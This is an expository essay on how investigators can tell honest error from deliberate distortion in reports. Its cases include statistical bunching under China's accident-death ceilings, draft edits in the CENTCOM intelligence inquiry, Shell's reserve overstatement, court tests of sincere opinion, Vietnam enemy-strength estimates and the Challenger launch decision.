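When a reward or penalty depends on a threshold, an investigator can look at how the reported figures are spread around it. Suppose engineers must send any component with an estimated failure rate of 1% or more for an expensive review. Among several hundred components, a smooth spread should put about as many estimates just below 1% as just above it, say 20 between 0.9% and 1% and 20 between 1% and 1.1%. If there are 32 in the lower range and only 8 in the upper, about 12 estimates have probably moved across the line. Economists call this surplus bunching, and it doesn't show which 12 of the 32 estimates moved.

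In 2004, the Chinese government began setting each province annual limits on accidental deaths, known as death ceilings. Road accidents, coal mining and several other categories had separate ceilings, and exceeding one could hold back officials' promotions. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling. Because accidents depend partly on luck, honest figures should be spread smoothly, with about as many provinces slightly over the ceiling as slightly under it.

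In all eight categories that Fisman and Wang examined, far fewer provinces reported totals just above the ceiling than just below it. There was mostly no such break in the totals for the first nine months of the year, before officials had to submit the count that would be compared with the ceiling. Officials also had ways to lower that count. According to a Chinese newspaper, a traffic death counted towards the ceiling only if the victim died within seven days, which gave officials a reason to keep victims alive for longer than that.

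Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, and Fisman and Wang write that they cannot rule out a real improvement in safety. But ordinary safety measures would not produce a break exactly at the ceiling. In a province with a ceiling of 3,000 deaths, which is close to the average for all categories together, luck alone would give the annual total a standard deviation of about 55 if deaths are independent. Officials can lower the likely total by making the roads safer, but they can't control it precisely enough to finish the year at 2,998 instead of 3,003, as they could by editing the count.

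In a small category, real safety measures could control the number of deaths more precisely. If a province has nearly used up its allowance of coal-mining deaths by December, its officials can prevent more by closing the mines until January. Coal was also the one category with a clear break in the nine-month figures. The breaks at the ceiling were smallest for fires and for accidents that killed at least three people. Officials probably find these deaths harder to hide or reclassify, so the difference fits manipulation better than it fits improved safety.

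Some provinces also made the promotion of local officials depend on staying under the ceilings. This was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points, from 19%, in the chance of exceeding a ceiling, although the statistical evidence for the effect is weak. Among provinces comfortably below their ceilings, the rule made almost no difference to the spread of reported deaths, so the extra pressure seems to have mattered mainly close to the ceiling.

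Unlike a death toll, which is a count, a risk estimate is a judgement about the future, and engineers can get it under a limit honestly. If they estimate a component's risk at 1.1%, they may redesign the component until the estimate is 0.9%, which is what the leader wants. Before she suspects anyone, she should check whether the components just below the limit were redesigned. If they weren't, and they also fail in service more often than estimated, she has better grounds for suspicion.

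### Rewards that change what people believe

A reporter's rewards can also shift a sincere estimate, as they did for the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment, so most incentive tests do not distinguish motivated reasoning from deliberate distortion.

The timing of the change can help to separate deliberate distortion from honest error. The team in the first section believes 2% and reports 1%, but would believe 4% with nothing at stake. If the leader removes the stake before the team sees any evidence, its report should rise from 1% to 4%. If she instead removes the stake after the team has formed its belief and asks for the estimate again that afternoon, the report should rise only to 2%, because a belief that took months to form probably won't change in a few hours. That one-point rise is the deliberate distortion. If losing the stake makes some members reconsider at once, the test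 will overstate how much was deliberate.

A leader can also run this test in the other direction. She collects sealed risk estimates for twenty projects when nobody has anything to gain from them. She then picks ten of the projects at random, announces a bonus for each one that goes ahead, and asks for all twenty estimates again the same day. If the estimates fall only for those ten, the teams are probably deliberately understating the risk, since they have had little time to persuade themselves that the risks are lower.

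None of the bank studies has this timing. Analysts at a weak bank may work under a capital shortage for months, long enough to become convinced that the softer model is better. Self-deception is a less plausible explanation for the jump between the Green and Yellow zones, because a fourth exception is a warning about the model and should make a sincere analyst raise the limit. But the evidence for that jump comes from only 24 observations.

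Bunching is hard to explain by self-deception when the figure is a simple count. Wishful thinking might lead an official to expect fewer deaths, but it wouldn't make the recorded total stop just below 3,000. Somebody had to know how close the count was to the limit. That person may have worked several levels below the official who signed the report, and the official may have believed it. Fisman and Wang quote a Chinese saying in which the village lies to the town and the town lies to the county, until the lie reaches the central government.

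Bunching in estimates is much weaker evidence of intent, because people tend to check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. An engineer who calculates 1.1% may look for a mistake, find an overcautious assumption and end up at 0.95%. If she had calculated 0.95% first, she would have stopped without noticing any assumption that was too optimistic. She believes her answer in both cases, but a department of such engineers would produce the same gap just above 1% as a department of engineers who lied.

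The loan officers' high ratings are harder to explain as honest error. If the officers had sincerely overrated their firms, they would have had to change their minds on schedule, in the third year with each firm. More likely, many of them knew about the trouble and kept quiet. But an officer who expects a colleague to check her work may also start to think more critically about it. You can't tell from the ratings alone which happened, but the dates in her files might show it. If she downgrades a firm in November because of a letter she received in March, she probably knew about the problem for eight months before she reported it.

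## Reading drafts, edits and private messages

Drafts, edits and private messages can show what a subordinate believed and when, and an investigator can compare this with the report. If an engineer emails a colleague on Monday that a part will fail 4% of the time, then tells her director 1% on Friday, she may have knowingly understated the risk, or she may have seen a new test result in between. The investigator has to find out what she learned between Monday and Friday.

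Drafts are usually weaker evidence of belief than private messages, because an analyst writes even a first draft as a report to someone who can reject it. However, a full set of drafts shows who changed what, so an investigator could use them to identify four managers who each cut an estimate by 20%.

### The Central Command inquiry

In August 2014, two months after Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, the United States began bombing the group. Analysts at US Central Command, the military headquarters that ran the campaign, assessed how Islamic State and the Iraqi government's forces were doing. In May 2015, one analyst complained that the command's intelligence leaders were making many small changes every day, which together created a false picture of Iraqi forces doing well and Islamic State struggling. A second analyst made a similar complaint.

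The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) describes the inquiry that followed. Investigators interviewed 120 witnesses under oath, some several times. According to *Statement of Glenn A. Fine* (2017), the acting Inspector General's testimony to Congress, they also collected more than 17 million files, including about 2 million emails, and used search terms to select 425,000 items to read.

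The witnesses disagreed sharply. Almost half of the analysts in the command's intelligence centre who gave an opinion thought that somebody was skewing their work, and they could point to real edits. Editors had changed "flee" to "leave" and "slow progress" to "deliberate progress". In one draft, Iraqi forces had lost control of a city, but in the final version they had "ceded the severely damaged city center" and moved to nearby neighbourhoods. Other witnesses said that the leaders wanted standard military terms and less emotional language. An editor with either motive could have made these changes. Analysts also tend to remember the edits that annoyed them, so their examples can't show which way most edits went.

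The investigators therefore drew a random sample of 140 from the 1,301 assessments of four types that Central Command had issued between May 2014 and September 2015. They found 3,442 drafts of these 140 and could identify both a first and a final version for 137. They compared the two versions both by judging the overall tone of each document and by classifying every edit.

The overall tone towards Islamic State changed in only 14 of the documents. The final version made the group look stronger than the first draft had in 9 of these, and weaker in 5. This goes against the allegation, and the investigators found the difference statistically significant at the 90% confidence level, their standard throughout. The tone towards Iraqi forces also changed in 14 documents, 8 times in their favour and 6 times against them, but this difference was not significant.

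The investigators counted 223 individual edits, of which 60 affected the tone. Of those 60, 45 concerned Islamic State: 30 made it look weaker and 15 made it look stronger, a difference the investigators did not find significant. The other 15 concerned Iraqi forces, with 7 making them look stronger and 8 weaker.

The Inspector General found a split of 9 to 5 significant but not one of 30 to 15, which is odd. If every change were an independent coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would happen about 42% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 30 to 15 only about 4% of the time. But edits are not independent, because one editor can soften five sentences in the same document. The sample also included more than half of the documents of one rare type but only about a tenth of those of the three common types, so the test has to weight them differently. These complications could explain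 the results, but they also leave both results too uncertain to settle the matter.

The timing matters too. October 2014 was when the intelligence leaders made major changes to how analysts produced and cleared their work. The investigators had chosen that month in advance as a boundary between periods. Adding up their figures on either side of it gives this:

| Change in how Islamic State looked | May to September 2014 | October 2014 to September 2015 |
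|---|---|---|
| Whole document: stronger | 6 | 3 |
| Whole document: weaker | 1 | 4 |
| Individual edit: stronger | 2 | 13 |
| Individual edit: weaker | 1 | 29 |

Most of the evidence against the allegation comes from before the changes, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from after them. The numbers are small, and regrouping figures after seeing them can produce patterns that are only luck. Still, the sample as a whole, whose results Fine himself called "mixed", doesn't clear the leaders of slanting the later documents.

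### What a count of edits leaves out

The investigators did not count new paragraphs or slides, because they couldn't tell whether an addition reflected new intelligence or a different view of the old intelligence. This was sensible, but it meant the count would miss an editor who made an assessment rosier by adding a paragraph. They counted an extensively rewritten paragraph as one change. They counted a document's overall tone as changed only if it moved between negative, neutral and positive, so a negative assessment could become much milder without its tone counting as changed.

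The sample of 45 edits was also small. Suppose 60% of all edits about Islamic State made it look weaker. Even if the edits were independent, a sample of this size would show a significant difference at the 90% confidence level only about one time in three. A finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the editing was balanced.

It was even harder to learn who had made an edit and why. Edits had changed the tone in 32 documents, but the Department of Defense Inspector General could identify who made the change, or at what level, in only 9. Investigators learned the reason in just one case, when the deputy director of intelligence had noted on the draft that the information was out of date and had already appeared elsewhere. That edit made Iraqi forces look weaker. For the other edits, they knew the direction of the change but not the reason. They had to rely on the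 interviews, the emails and a review of each example the witnesses gave to conclude that nobody had deliberately distorted intelligence.

The most serious gap in the count is that it misses what analysts softened or left out before the first draft. The Inspector General believed that some analysts censored themselves because they thought their leaders had a preferred story, and that some did not try to submit assessments that conflicted with it. One manager explained that after a three-star general has berated you often enough, you start looking for less inflammatory ways to put things. Prendergast's model of yes men predicts this behaviour. If it is common, editors have little left to soften, so very effective pressure could produce fewer suspicious edits than less effective pressure.

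A leader who audits drafts in her own organisation can close some of these gaps with little effort. She can require editors to give a reason for any change to a risk estimate and to mark which additions are based on new evidence. An editor can still invent a reason, but the investigator will then have a specific claim to check. She can also ask analysts to record their estimates before they discuss them with anyone senior.

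### More optimistic than other agencies

Five months before the Inspector General reported, a congressional inquiry reached a much harsher conclusion. The House Joint Task Force (2016) compared Central Command's finished assessments of four campaigns in Iraq with those of other American intelligence agencies. It found Central Command consistently more positive than the other agencies, and typically more positive than events justified.

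The task force had less evidence. It interviewed five analysts, three senior leaders and two other officials, spoke by phone with the analyst who had first complained, and received only some of the documents it asked for. Four more analysts declined to talk to it, and Defense Department officials sat in on the interviews. All three of its members were Republicans investigating a Democratic administration's war, although the Los Angeles Times' *Republican House report says U.S. military manipulated intelligence on Islamic State* (2016) noted that they did not accuse the White House of manipulating anything.

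Both inquiries can be right because they measured different things. The task force compared Central Command's final assessments with those of other agencies, while the Inspector General compared the first and final drafts of a sample of Central Command's assessments. If other agencies rated Islamic State's strength at 7 out of 10, and Central Command's analysts wrote 5 and their editors left it at 5, the task force would find a gap of two points and the Inspector General would find no change.

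The Inspector General's own witnesses support this reading. Intelligence officials outside the command told investigators that its assessments were reasonable, but several thought they were more optimistic than their own. One senior official in the campaign said they were within the feasible range, but probably at its "most aspirational" end. None of these officials had compared the assessments systematically. At the House Armed Services Committee hearing *Department of Defense Inspector General Report* (2017), Fine said that many of his recommendations were consistent with the task force's, so the two inquiries disagreed more about what the command's leaders had intended than about how to fix the command.

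A gap like this can arise without anyone lying. Central Command received reports from troops who were advising Iraqi forces, and its director of intelligence often said that other agencies did not see them. If he trusted those reports, he had an honest reason to be more optimistic. But some of the troops were judging forces they were training, so the reports themselves may have been optimistic. No one the task force interviewed could recall field reports being used to justify a gloomier assessment.

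Some analysts also said that bad news needed more confirmation than good news. A rule like this can slant an assessment even if nobody edits the text. Suppose analysts have ten true pieces of good news and ten of bad, and can confirm only half of each. If only bad news needs confirmation before publication, readers will see ten encouraging facts and five discouraging ones. Leaders who enforce the rule may think they are upholding high standards, much as an engineer may recheck an unwelcome 1.1% but accept a welcome 0.95%. Such motivated reasoning would explain the results of both inquiries at least as well as a deliberate plan would.

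In early 2015, the head of Central Command told Congress that Islamic State was in a "defensive crouch". His intelligence leaders later told the task force that this had not been their best assessment at the time. That doesn't show that he lied, because he had other sources and may have believed what he said. In a large organisation it is difficult to compare a person's report with their belief, because the people who form the estimates are seldom the ones who announce them.

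### When the messages match the report's author

Investigators could make that comparison in the case of Shell's overstated oil reserves. A company's proved reserves are the oil and gas it is reasonably certain it can produce, and investors watch the figure closely. In January 2004, Shell announced that it would reclassify 3.9 billion barrels it had wrongly counted as proved. By April, the correction to its reserves for the end of 2002 had grown to 4.35 billion barrels, more than a fifth of the total it had originally reported.

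The company's audit committee hired the law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell to find out who had known. In under two months, the lawyers interviewed more than 90 people and reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages. Shell's *The report to the Group Audit Committee and the reserves recategorisation review* (2004) includes a summary of what they found. Much of it was in messages of Walter van de Vijver, who had taken over exploration and production in 2001 from Philip Watts, who had become chairman.

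In February 2002, van de Vijver warned Shell's top executives that as much as 2.3 billion barrels of its reserves might not satisfy American rules. He wrote to them again that July but left out the conflict with the rules. In November 2003, after Watts gave him a poor performance review, he emailed Watts that he was "sick and tired about lying" about the reserves. A few weeks later, his staff sent him a paper which concluded that the company had to tell investors without delay if management accepted that the published figures were materially wrong. He replied the same day that the paper was "absolute dynamite" and "needs to be destroyed".

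The best evidence is a pair of statements he made on the same question. On 8 December 2003, he asked colleagues whether they could really claim to have only recently discovered the problems in Oman and Nigeria, and wrote that he thought they had known much earlier. On 5 February 2004, he told journalists and analysts that the "shock outcome" of reviews in those two countries had prompted the company to look at its reserves worldwide. The first statement shows what he believed about the fact he later reported, and it is hard to think of anything he could have learned in between that would reconcile the two.

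Van de Vijver also left a record of how he had softened bad news for his own superiors. In a confidential note to himself in September 2002, he wrote that he had passed on his concerns carefully to avoid undermining the previous leadership, and that senior people might therefore not have grasped how serious the problem was. The note should be read with some suspicion, because he may have written it to protect himself and he had an interest in blaming his predecessor. But he also admits something in it that reflects badly on him, and Shell did later withdraw many of the reserves he had questioned. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shell Execs Knew Reserves Were Overstated*, his lawyer complained that the law firm had left out his client's "extraordinary efforts". That may also be true, since someone can press for a correction in private while helping to delay it in public.

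The messages are weaker evidence about Watts, who said in 2004 that he had always believed the company's reserves complied with the rules overall. The warnings prove that people had told him otherwise, but not that he agreed. An email is evidence of what its sender thought, so to show what the recipient thought, an investigator needs a reply or some action that makes sense only if he accepted the warning. In May 2002, Watts urged van de Vijver to leave "no stone unturned" in replacing all the oil and gas that Shell produced that year with new reserves. He could have written this because he thought the old reserves were sound or because he worried that they weren't.

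The documents reveal even less about how the overstatement began. In 1997, Shell added more than 500 million barrels for Gorgon, a gas field off Australia. The lawyers found no written record of who had decided this or why, and Watts, who ran the division at the time, said he didn't remember it. The company's internal guidelines then allowed staff to count gas if they expected to find a market for it, a looser standard than the American one, so whoever made the entry may have been sincere. A later official said that Gorgon "stuck out like a sore thumb" but was too big to remove. By then the number could no longer be an innocent mistake, at least for him. A figure can start as honest error and become strategic distortion without anyone changing it, once the people who keep reporting it learn that it is wrong. An investigator therefore has to ask what people believed each time they repeated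 the figure.

### When the warnings were there and nobody acted

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos Capital Management, which invested former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang's fortune, could not pay what it owed. The bank's board commissioned a report from the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021), whose lawyers and advisers conducted more than 80 interviews over three months. They also had more than 10 million documents to draw on, according to Finadium's *Credit Suisse Group publishes the report of the independent external investigation*.

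The investigators of Credit Suisse's Archegos loss found no evidence of fraud or other illegal activity. They blamed a "fundamental failure of management and controls" in a business that was trying to maximise short-term profits (Lincoln Daily News, *Credit Suisse's Archegos post mortem slams management*, 2021). The bank's systems had identified the risks, but the unit that dealt with Archegos "systematically ignored" them, according to the report as quoted in Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*. Senior managers knew nothing of the bank's exposure until Archegos collapsed (Hetzner, *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss*, 2021).

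An executive at Shell had written that the figures were wrong, but the warnings at Credit Suisse came from the bank's computer systems and don't show what any employee believed. An employee who sees the same alert every week may come to regard it as noise. To show distortion, an investigator would need evidence that particular people took the warnings seriously and then told their superiors something milder.

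How people handle money is often better evidence of their beliefs than what they write. In the days before Archegos collapsed, Credit Suisse returned $2.4 billion of the collateral it held in case the client couldn't pay. Employees who thought Archegos was about to fail would hardly have done this unless a contract required it. The payment suggests that they had badly misjudged the client, although their interest in keeping its business may have contributed to the mistake.

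A finding of no fraud also depends on which questions the investigators asked. The article *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* pointed out that American rules required the bank's board or the unit's chief executive to review quarterly risk reports, and that the law firm had not discussed this duty. If a senior manager did read those reports, the claim that nobody at the top knew would need to be re-examined. If nobody read them, accurate information reached the right office but had no effect.

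The bank punished 23 people, removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay without having to prove that anyone had lied. A leader can likewise replace someone who ignored clear warnings without first deciding whether he understood them, as long as she doesn't call him a liar.

### What courts count as a sincere opinion

Judges have had to decide when a sincere but mistaken opinion is unlawful, and two US Supreme Court decisions offer tests that a leader can adapt. In *Omnicare* (2015), a company that supplied medicines to nursing homes had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued it over payments from drug manufacturers. The investors did not argue that the company had doubted its own statement.

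The Court held that an opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. It is false if the speaker doesn't hold it, because "we believe" is a claim about what the speaker believes. An opinion may also contain a false supporting fact. Even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. A company needn't mention every doubt, however. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had reservations, leaving out those reservations would not necessarily mislead anyone.

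Suppose an engineer reports, "We believe the failure rate is 1%", when the true rate is 5%. If she believed 1% and had tested the part properly, she made an honest mistake. If she believed 2%, her statement was false regardless of the true rate. If she believed 1% but had run no tests, and her director would naturally assume that she had, she misled him without saying anything she disbelieved. An investigator can check whether she ran tests without knowing what she believed. The rule about omissions is therefore useful against motivated reasoning, because people who have talked themselves into a low estimate often leave visible gaps in the work behind it.

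*SuperValu* (2023) concerned whether two supermarket chains with pharmacies had knowingly misreported their prices to government health programmes. The chains had to report their "usual and customary" prices, and whistleblowers accused them of reporting their higher retail prices while selling to many customers at a discount. The chains replied that "usual and customary" was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it as they did, so what they had thought at the time did not matter.

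The Court unanimously disagreed. It held that what mattered was the companies' own beliefs when they submitted their claims, not what someone else might reasonably have believed or what their lawyers thought of afterwards. The justices compared them to a driver who passes a sign reading only "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds" after a police officer has told him that morning that anything above 50 miles an hour is unreasonable. He can't use the sign's vague wording as an excuse for going faster. The Court did not decide what the companies had believed, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

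Risk estimates leave just as much room for later excuses. A team that reported 1% can nearly always find a defensible method that gives 1%, especially if it has a year to look. Under the reasoning in *SuperValu*, the investigator should ask whether the team used that method and believed in it at the time of the report. Emails from that week are better evidence of this than an excellent technical defence written after the failure.

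Under *SuperValu*, people also act knowingly if they deliberately avoid learning the truth, or if they make a statement despite being aware of a substantial risk that it is false. That would cover an engineer who cancels a test because he suspects it will go badly. It would not cover someone who sincerely saw no such risk, however foolish she was. Both cases concern statements to outsiders under particular statutes, and neither makes an employee legally liable for a bad internal estimate, but a leader can still ask the same questions about one.

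### Missing files and talk that nobody wrote down

Files can disappear for mundane reasons. One of the analysts who complained about Central Command could not find a slide on which the deputy director had allegedly objected to the word "retreat", and then discovered that whole folders of drafts from August to October 2014 were missing. The Department of Defense Inspector General traced the deletions to two members of the production team, who said that they had run out of storage space and deleted the oldest files first. The backup servers kept deleted files for at most 60 days, so the drafts could no longer be recovered from them when the investigation began.

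The investigators recovered most of the drafts anyway, because people had emailed them to one another. They found nine versions of the slide. The command also automatically saved a separate copy of every email its senior officials sent or received and kept it for at least seven years, so its intelligence leaders could not have destroyed theirs. A leader who wants a usable record should set up such automatic copying before there is anything to investigate. She should also remember that honest staff often clear out old folders before she treats a gap in the files as a sign of guilt.

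A written order to destroy a particular paper is much stronger evidence. When van de Vijver gave such an order at Shell, the paper's author went to the company's lawyers, and several people kept copies. But van de Vijver's own electronic copy was gone from his inbox. His division had also just moved offices and thrown away paper files to go paperless, so the investigators couldn't rule out that handwritten notes had been lost too. Even his order does not quite prove that he thought the figures were false, since the legal advice alone could have frightened him, but his other messages make that innocent explanation hard to accept.

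People say many of the most important things aloud. Watts and van de Vijver discussed the reserves over a private dinner in 2002, and an investigator who wants to know what they agreed has to rely on the accounts of two men with opposite interests. At Central Command, analysts met their leaders in October 2014 to complain that they could present only good news. Five days later, one analyst wrote to colleagues that a senior official had twice told people who were "not on board" with how the command did business to find other jobs.

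That email is about as good a record of a conversation as one can expect, because its author wrote it within a week, to people he trusted, and before there was any inquiry. Yet the accounts of others in the room differed. One analyst also remembered the official telling people to support the leaders or leave, but another took him to mean that they should be team players. A third could not recall the remark and explained that he had been exhausted at the time. The email is good evidence that the official said something close to what it reports, and that at least one analyst heard a threat, but it can't show what the official meant.

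People sometimes disagree about whether a conversation took place. The commander of the intelligence centre said he had told the director of intelligence eight or ten times that analysts felt the director was imposing a story on them, but the director remembered one occasion. Subordinates have good reason to write a short note after each warning, since such notes would have shown how often the director was warned.

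Employees who expect an inquiry can have their frank discussions in person instead of in writing. An inbox with nothing damaging in it is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when employees are careful about what they write than when they are not.

### Reading messages when the outcome is known

Investigators read messages after a failure, when anyone who already suspects a cover-up can mistake an ordinary phrase for a confession. In 2015, Fox News reported that Central Command's analysts had been told by email to "cut it out" and "toe the line". The Department of Defense Inspector General searched about 2 million emails and found neither phrase in connection with the campaign. One senior analyst did use "toe the line" in her interview, but she meant that the deputy director wanted assessments to stay consistent from day to day unless analysts could explain the change.

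A large archive is likely to contain messages that look damning even if everyone was honest. Suppose that in an honest department, one email in 100,000 contains a joke, a complaint or a careless phrase that would look damning after a disaster. An archive of 2 million emails should then contain about 20 of them, so quoting three in a report does not distinguish the department from an honest one. A message is stronger evidence the more precisely it refers to the disputed estimate, because fewer innocent people could have written it. For example, few honest people write that they are tired of lying about a specific figure that they are still helping to defend.

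Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose an engineer wrote worried emails about ten parts, and one of those parts failed. An inquiry will quote the email about that part. Before concluding that her manager ignored an obvious danger, the investigator should read the other nine emails to see whether they sounded any different. Inquiries into wars and spaceflight accidents have the same problem, because everyone reading the records already knows the outcome.

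To keep knowledge of the outcome from biasing how messages are read, a leader can ask an outsider to read them without knowing which project failed. The leader collects messages from the failed project and from several similar projects that went well, removes the names and any mention of the outcome, and asks the outsider which teams seem to have reported less risk than they believed. If the outsider picks the failed project no more often than the others, its messages were probably ordinary. If the outsider picks it at once, and can point to a sentence in which someone gave a different number from the one in the report, the leader has reason to ask that person about the difference.

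## Three historical cases judged from the archives

Three failures left enough records for an outsider to apply these methods. American officials reported too few enemies in Vietnam in 1967, too little danger before *Challenger* broke up in 1986, and too many weapons in Iraq in 2002. People still disagree about how much the officials believed what they reported.

### Vietnam, 1967

In the summer of 1967, the American military command in Saigon put the enemy's strength in South Vietnam at just under 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who had studied captured documents since early 1966, had concluded that the total was about 600,000. The CIA's formal estimators did not go that high, but in May the agency told the State Department that the number was probably around 500,000. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history Harold Ford wrote for the CIA, shows that the two sides disagreed mostly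 about irregulars, meaning guerrillas and part-time village militia. The command's figure for them was still close to a small team's guess from early 1962.

The command needed to show progress. It had predicted that the enemy would soon lose men faster than it could replace them, and a sudden jump in the count of enemy troops would have cast doubt on that claim. General William Westmoreland, who led the command, also wanted more American troops, and a higher count might have helped him argue for them. But Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme under him, told the CIA that higher figures would cause political problems precisely because Westmoreland was asking for troops.

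On 20 August, Westmoreland's deputy, Creighton Abrams, sent a cable about the coming national intelligence estimate. He wrote that including the militia would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, but the command had told the press it was about 299,000. The command had been "projecting an image of success", he wrote, and reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the increase. He wanted the militia left out. Six days later, according to the index of trial documents compiled by the historian Edwin Moïse, the admiral in charge of American forces in the Pacific insisted that the estimate must not even mention the militia, because readers who saw it mentioned would work out the larger total.

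In September, George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, took a team to Saigon to agree on a number. He cabled home that the command was stonewalling, "obviously under orders", and that Westmoreland had in effect told his staff to keep the total below 300,000. Carver inferred this, since nobody had shown him an order. But Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran the command's counting section, had already told George Allen, another CIA officer, that his hands were tied. By Allen's account, Hawkins said he believed the total was 500,000 but had to stay within 300,000. Investigators seldom find a single conversation that reveals what a subordinate believed, what he reported and why the two differed.

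After three days of argument, Carver gave way. The two sides agreed on 249,000 for military forces, 85,000 for political cadres and no number for the militia. Ford could not establish whether the CIA's director, Richard Helms, had ordered the concession. Helms said in 1992 that he had wanted an agreed figure and that it "didn't mean a damn" which one. Most of the CIA's Vietnam analysts still believed the enemy was much larger, so by signing the agreement the agency also reported a figure its own experts did not believe.

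### Whether the militia belonged in the count

Westmoreland argued in his defence that the militia had no offensive capability and so did not belong in a count of military strength, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CBS Westmoreland Story Substantiated, Producer Says* (1985). The argument has some merit, since *Viet Cong Order of Battle* explains that the CIA wanted to count everyone the enemy could use to wage war, while the command wanted to identify the enemy's armed military elements. A later CIA account also says that the two sides differed over how to characterise the various groups as well as how to count them.

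The final estimate, which the CIA (1967) issued on 13 November, left the militia out of its military total of "at least 223,000-248,000". It described the militia as largely unarmed villagers of all ages, many of them women. CIA analysts thought they served mostly part-time and near home. The estimate also made clear that the whole enemy organisation was considerably larger than that total.

Four days before the estimate came out, Adams put his objections on file in the CIA's *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967). Setting them beside the estimate shows how much of the gap was a matter of definition:

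| Group | Final estimate | Adams's view |
|---|---|---|
| Regular troops | About 118,000 | Too low, because many small local units were missing |
| Support troops | At least 35,000 to 40,000 | Perhaps twice as many |
| Guerrillas | 70,000 to 90,000 | The upper figure should be at least 120,000 |
| Political organisation | 75,000 to 85,000, outside the military total | At least 100,000 |
| Militia | No figure | The command's own September draft had 120,000 |

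The first three rows add up to the published total. Adding the political organisation and the command's own figure for the militia gives 418,000 to 453,000. The choice of which groups to count therefore accounts for about 200,000 of the difference between the estimate and Adams's total of "something over half a million".

But printing the militia on a separate line would easily have settled a sincere disagreement about definitions. Komer opposed any number for them because it would produce a "politically unacceptable" total of more than 400,000. The command had also counted militia for years, and the idea of dropping them came up within weeks of a May 1967 study in which its own intelligence staff greatly raised its estimate of their number. The final estimate omitted a figure, citing lack of evidence, and Adams replied that the same could be said of any number about the enemy.

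The count of support troops also shrank, although nobody proposed to drop that category. The first draft of the estimate put them at 75,000 to 100,000. Later drafts cut this to 50,000 to 75,000, then to 40,000 to 60,000, and finally to "at least" 35,000 to 40,000, with a warning that the number could be considerably higher. Somebody then deleted the warning. An honest review of thin evidence might have produced these cuts, but Marshall Lynn, who analysed the enemy's supply units for the command, later swore that he had received an order at about that time to lower his estimates.

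At the end of January 1968, the enemy attacked across the country in the Tet Offensive. By March, the CIA had concluded that there had been 142,000 enemy regular troops the previous November, 20% more than the estimated 118,000, not counting militia. This shows that the estimate was too low even by the command's definition, but not that anyone at the command knew it in November.

### What the libel trial added

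In 1982, the television network CBS accused Westmoreland of deceiving President Johnson about the enemy's strength, and he sued for $120 million. Joseph McChristian, his former intelligence chief, testified that Westmoreland had refused in May 1967 to forward a cable with sharply higher estimates. Hawkins testified that Westmoreland had called such estimates "politically unacceptable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Some Tell Admiration for General*. McGrory's *One Tunnel Finally Ends* (1985) reports that Hawkins also incriminated himself, testifying that he had ordered further cuts that he considered improper. People seldom invent evidence of their own misconduct, so this admission makes the rest of his account easier to believe.

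Westmoreland dropped the suit days before the jury would have considered it, so the trial produced no finding. The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported that he was satisfied CBS had recognised his patriotism, while CBS stood by its programme. Most of the jurors who spoke to reporters leaned towards CBS, but several were still unsure of the truth after 18 weeks of evidence.

The documents and testimony are strong evidence that the command knowingly reported too low a number. Moïse agrees, although he criticises CBS for giving little airtime to witnesses who denied it. He also thinks the programme was wrong to suggest that the president had been kept ignorant. Johnson's national security adviser had warned him that the press might seize on the earlier underestimate and revive talk of a "credibility gap". So the low figure was probably meant more for the public than for the president, and an inquiry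 that looked only for a deceived superior would have missed the distortion.

The case against Westmoreland personally is weaker, because no document quoted in Ford's history records how many enemies he thought there were. He may have sincerely believed that the militia were harmless and that including them made the total misleading. Carver continued to defend the agreed figures as roughly right, because the enemy could not follow up its offensive. But even if 300,000 was a defensible number, that doesn't explain why officers who believed the number was 500,000 had to defend it. Colonel Daniel Graham, who had argued the command's case against Carver, told Allen years later that "of course" he had not believed the figure. Allen had been on the other side of the dispute, so his memory deserves some caution, but McChristian and Hawkins gave similar evidence under oath.

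### Challenger, 1986

Feynman found that managers and engineers disagreed about the risk to the whole shuttle, as they did about its main engines. Managers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have expected to lose one shuttle in 274 years of daily launches.

At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the shuttle had a 79% chance (0.99 to the 24th power) of making its first 24 flights without a loss, so that record could not show that the engineers were wrong. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in the loss of the crew. The chance of two or more losses in that many missions is 39% if the risk is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

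The managers were therefore badly wrong, but the two numbers don't show whether they knew it. NASA had promised Congress cheap, routine spaceflight and was aiming for 24 flights a year, so its managers had as much reason to believe the risk was low as to report that it was.

The records about the booster seals are more revealing. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned his vice-president for engineering that a seal failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the evening before the launch, with temperatures forecast to fall well below freezing overnight, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch with the seals colder than 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA's booster managers objected strongly. Thiokol asked for a break, and a senior manager told the same vice-president to "take off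 your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Half an hour later, four Thiokol managers approved the launch without giving the engineers a vote.

No new test result arrived during that half hour, but the company now knew its main customer was unhappy. That makes the reversal close to an accidental incentive test. The Rogers Commission, on which Feynman served, concluded in 1986 that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the NASA officials who gave the final approval had never heard about the engineers' objection.

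### How a known fault became acceptable

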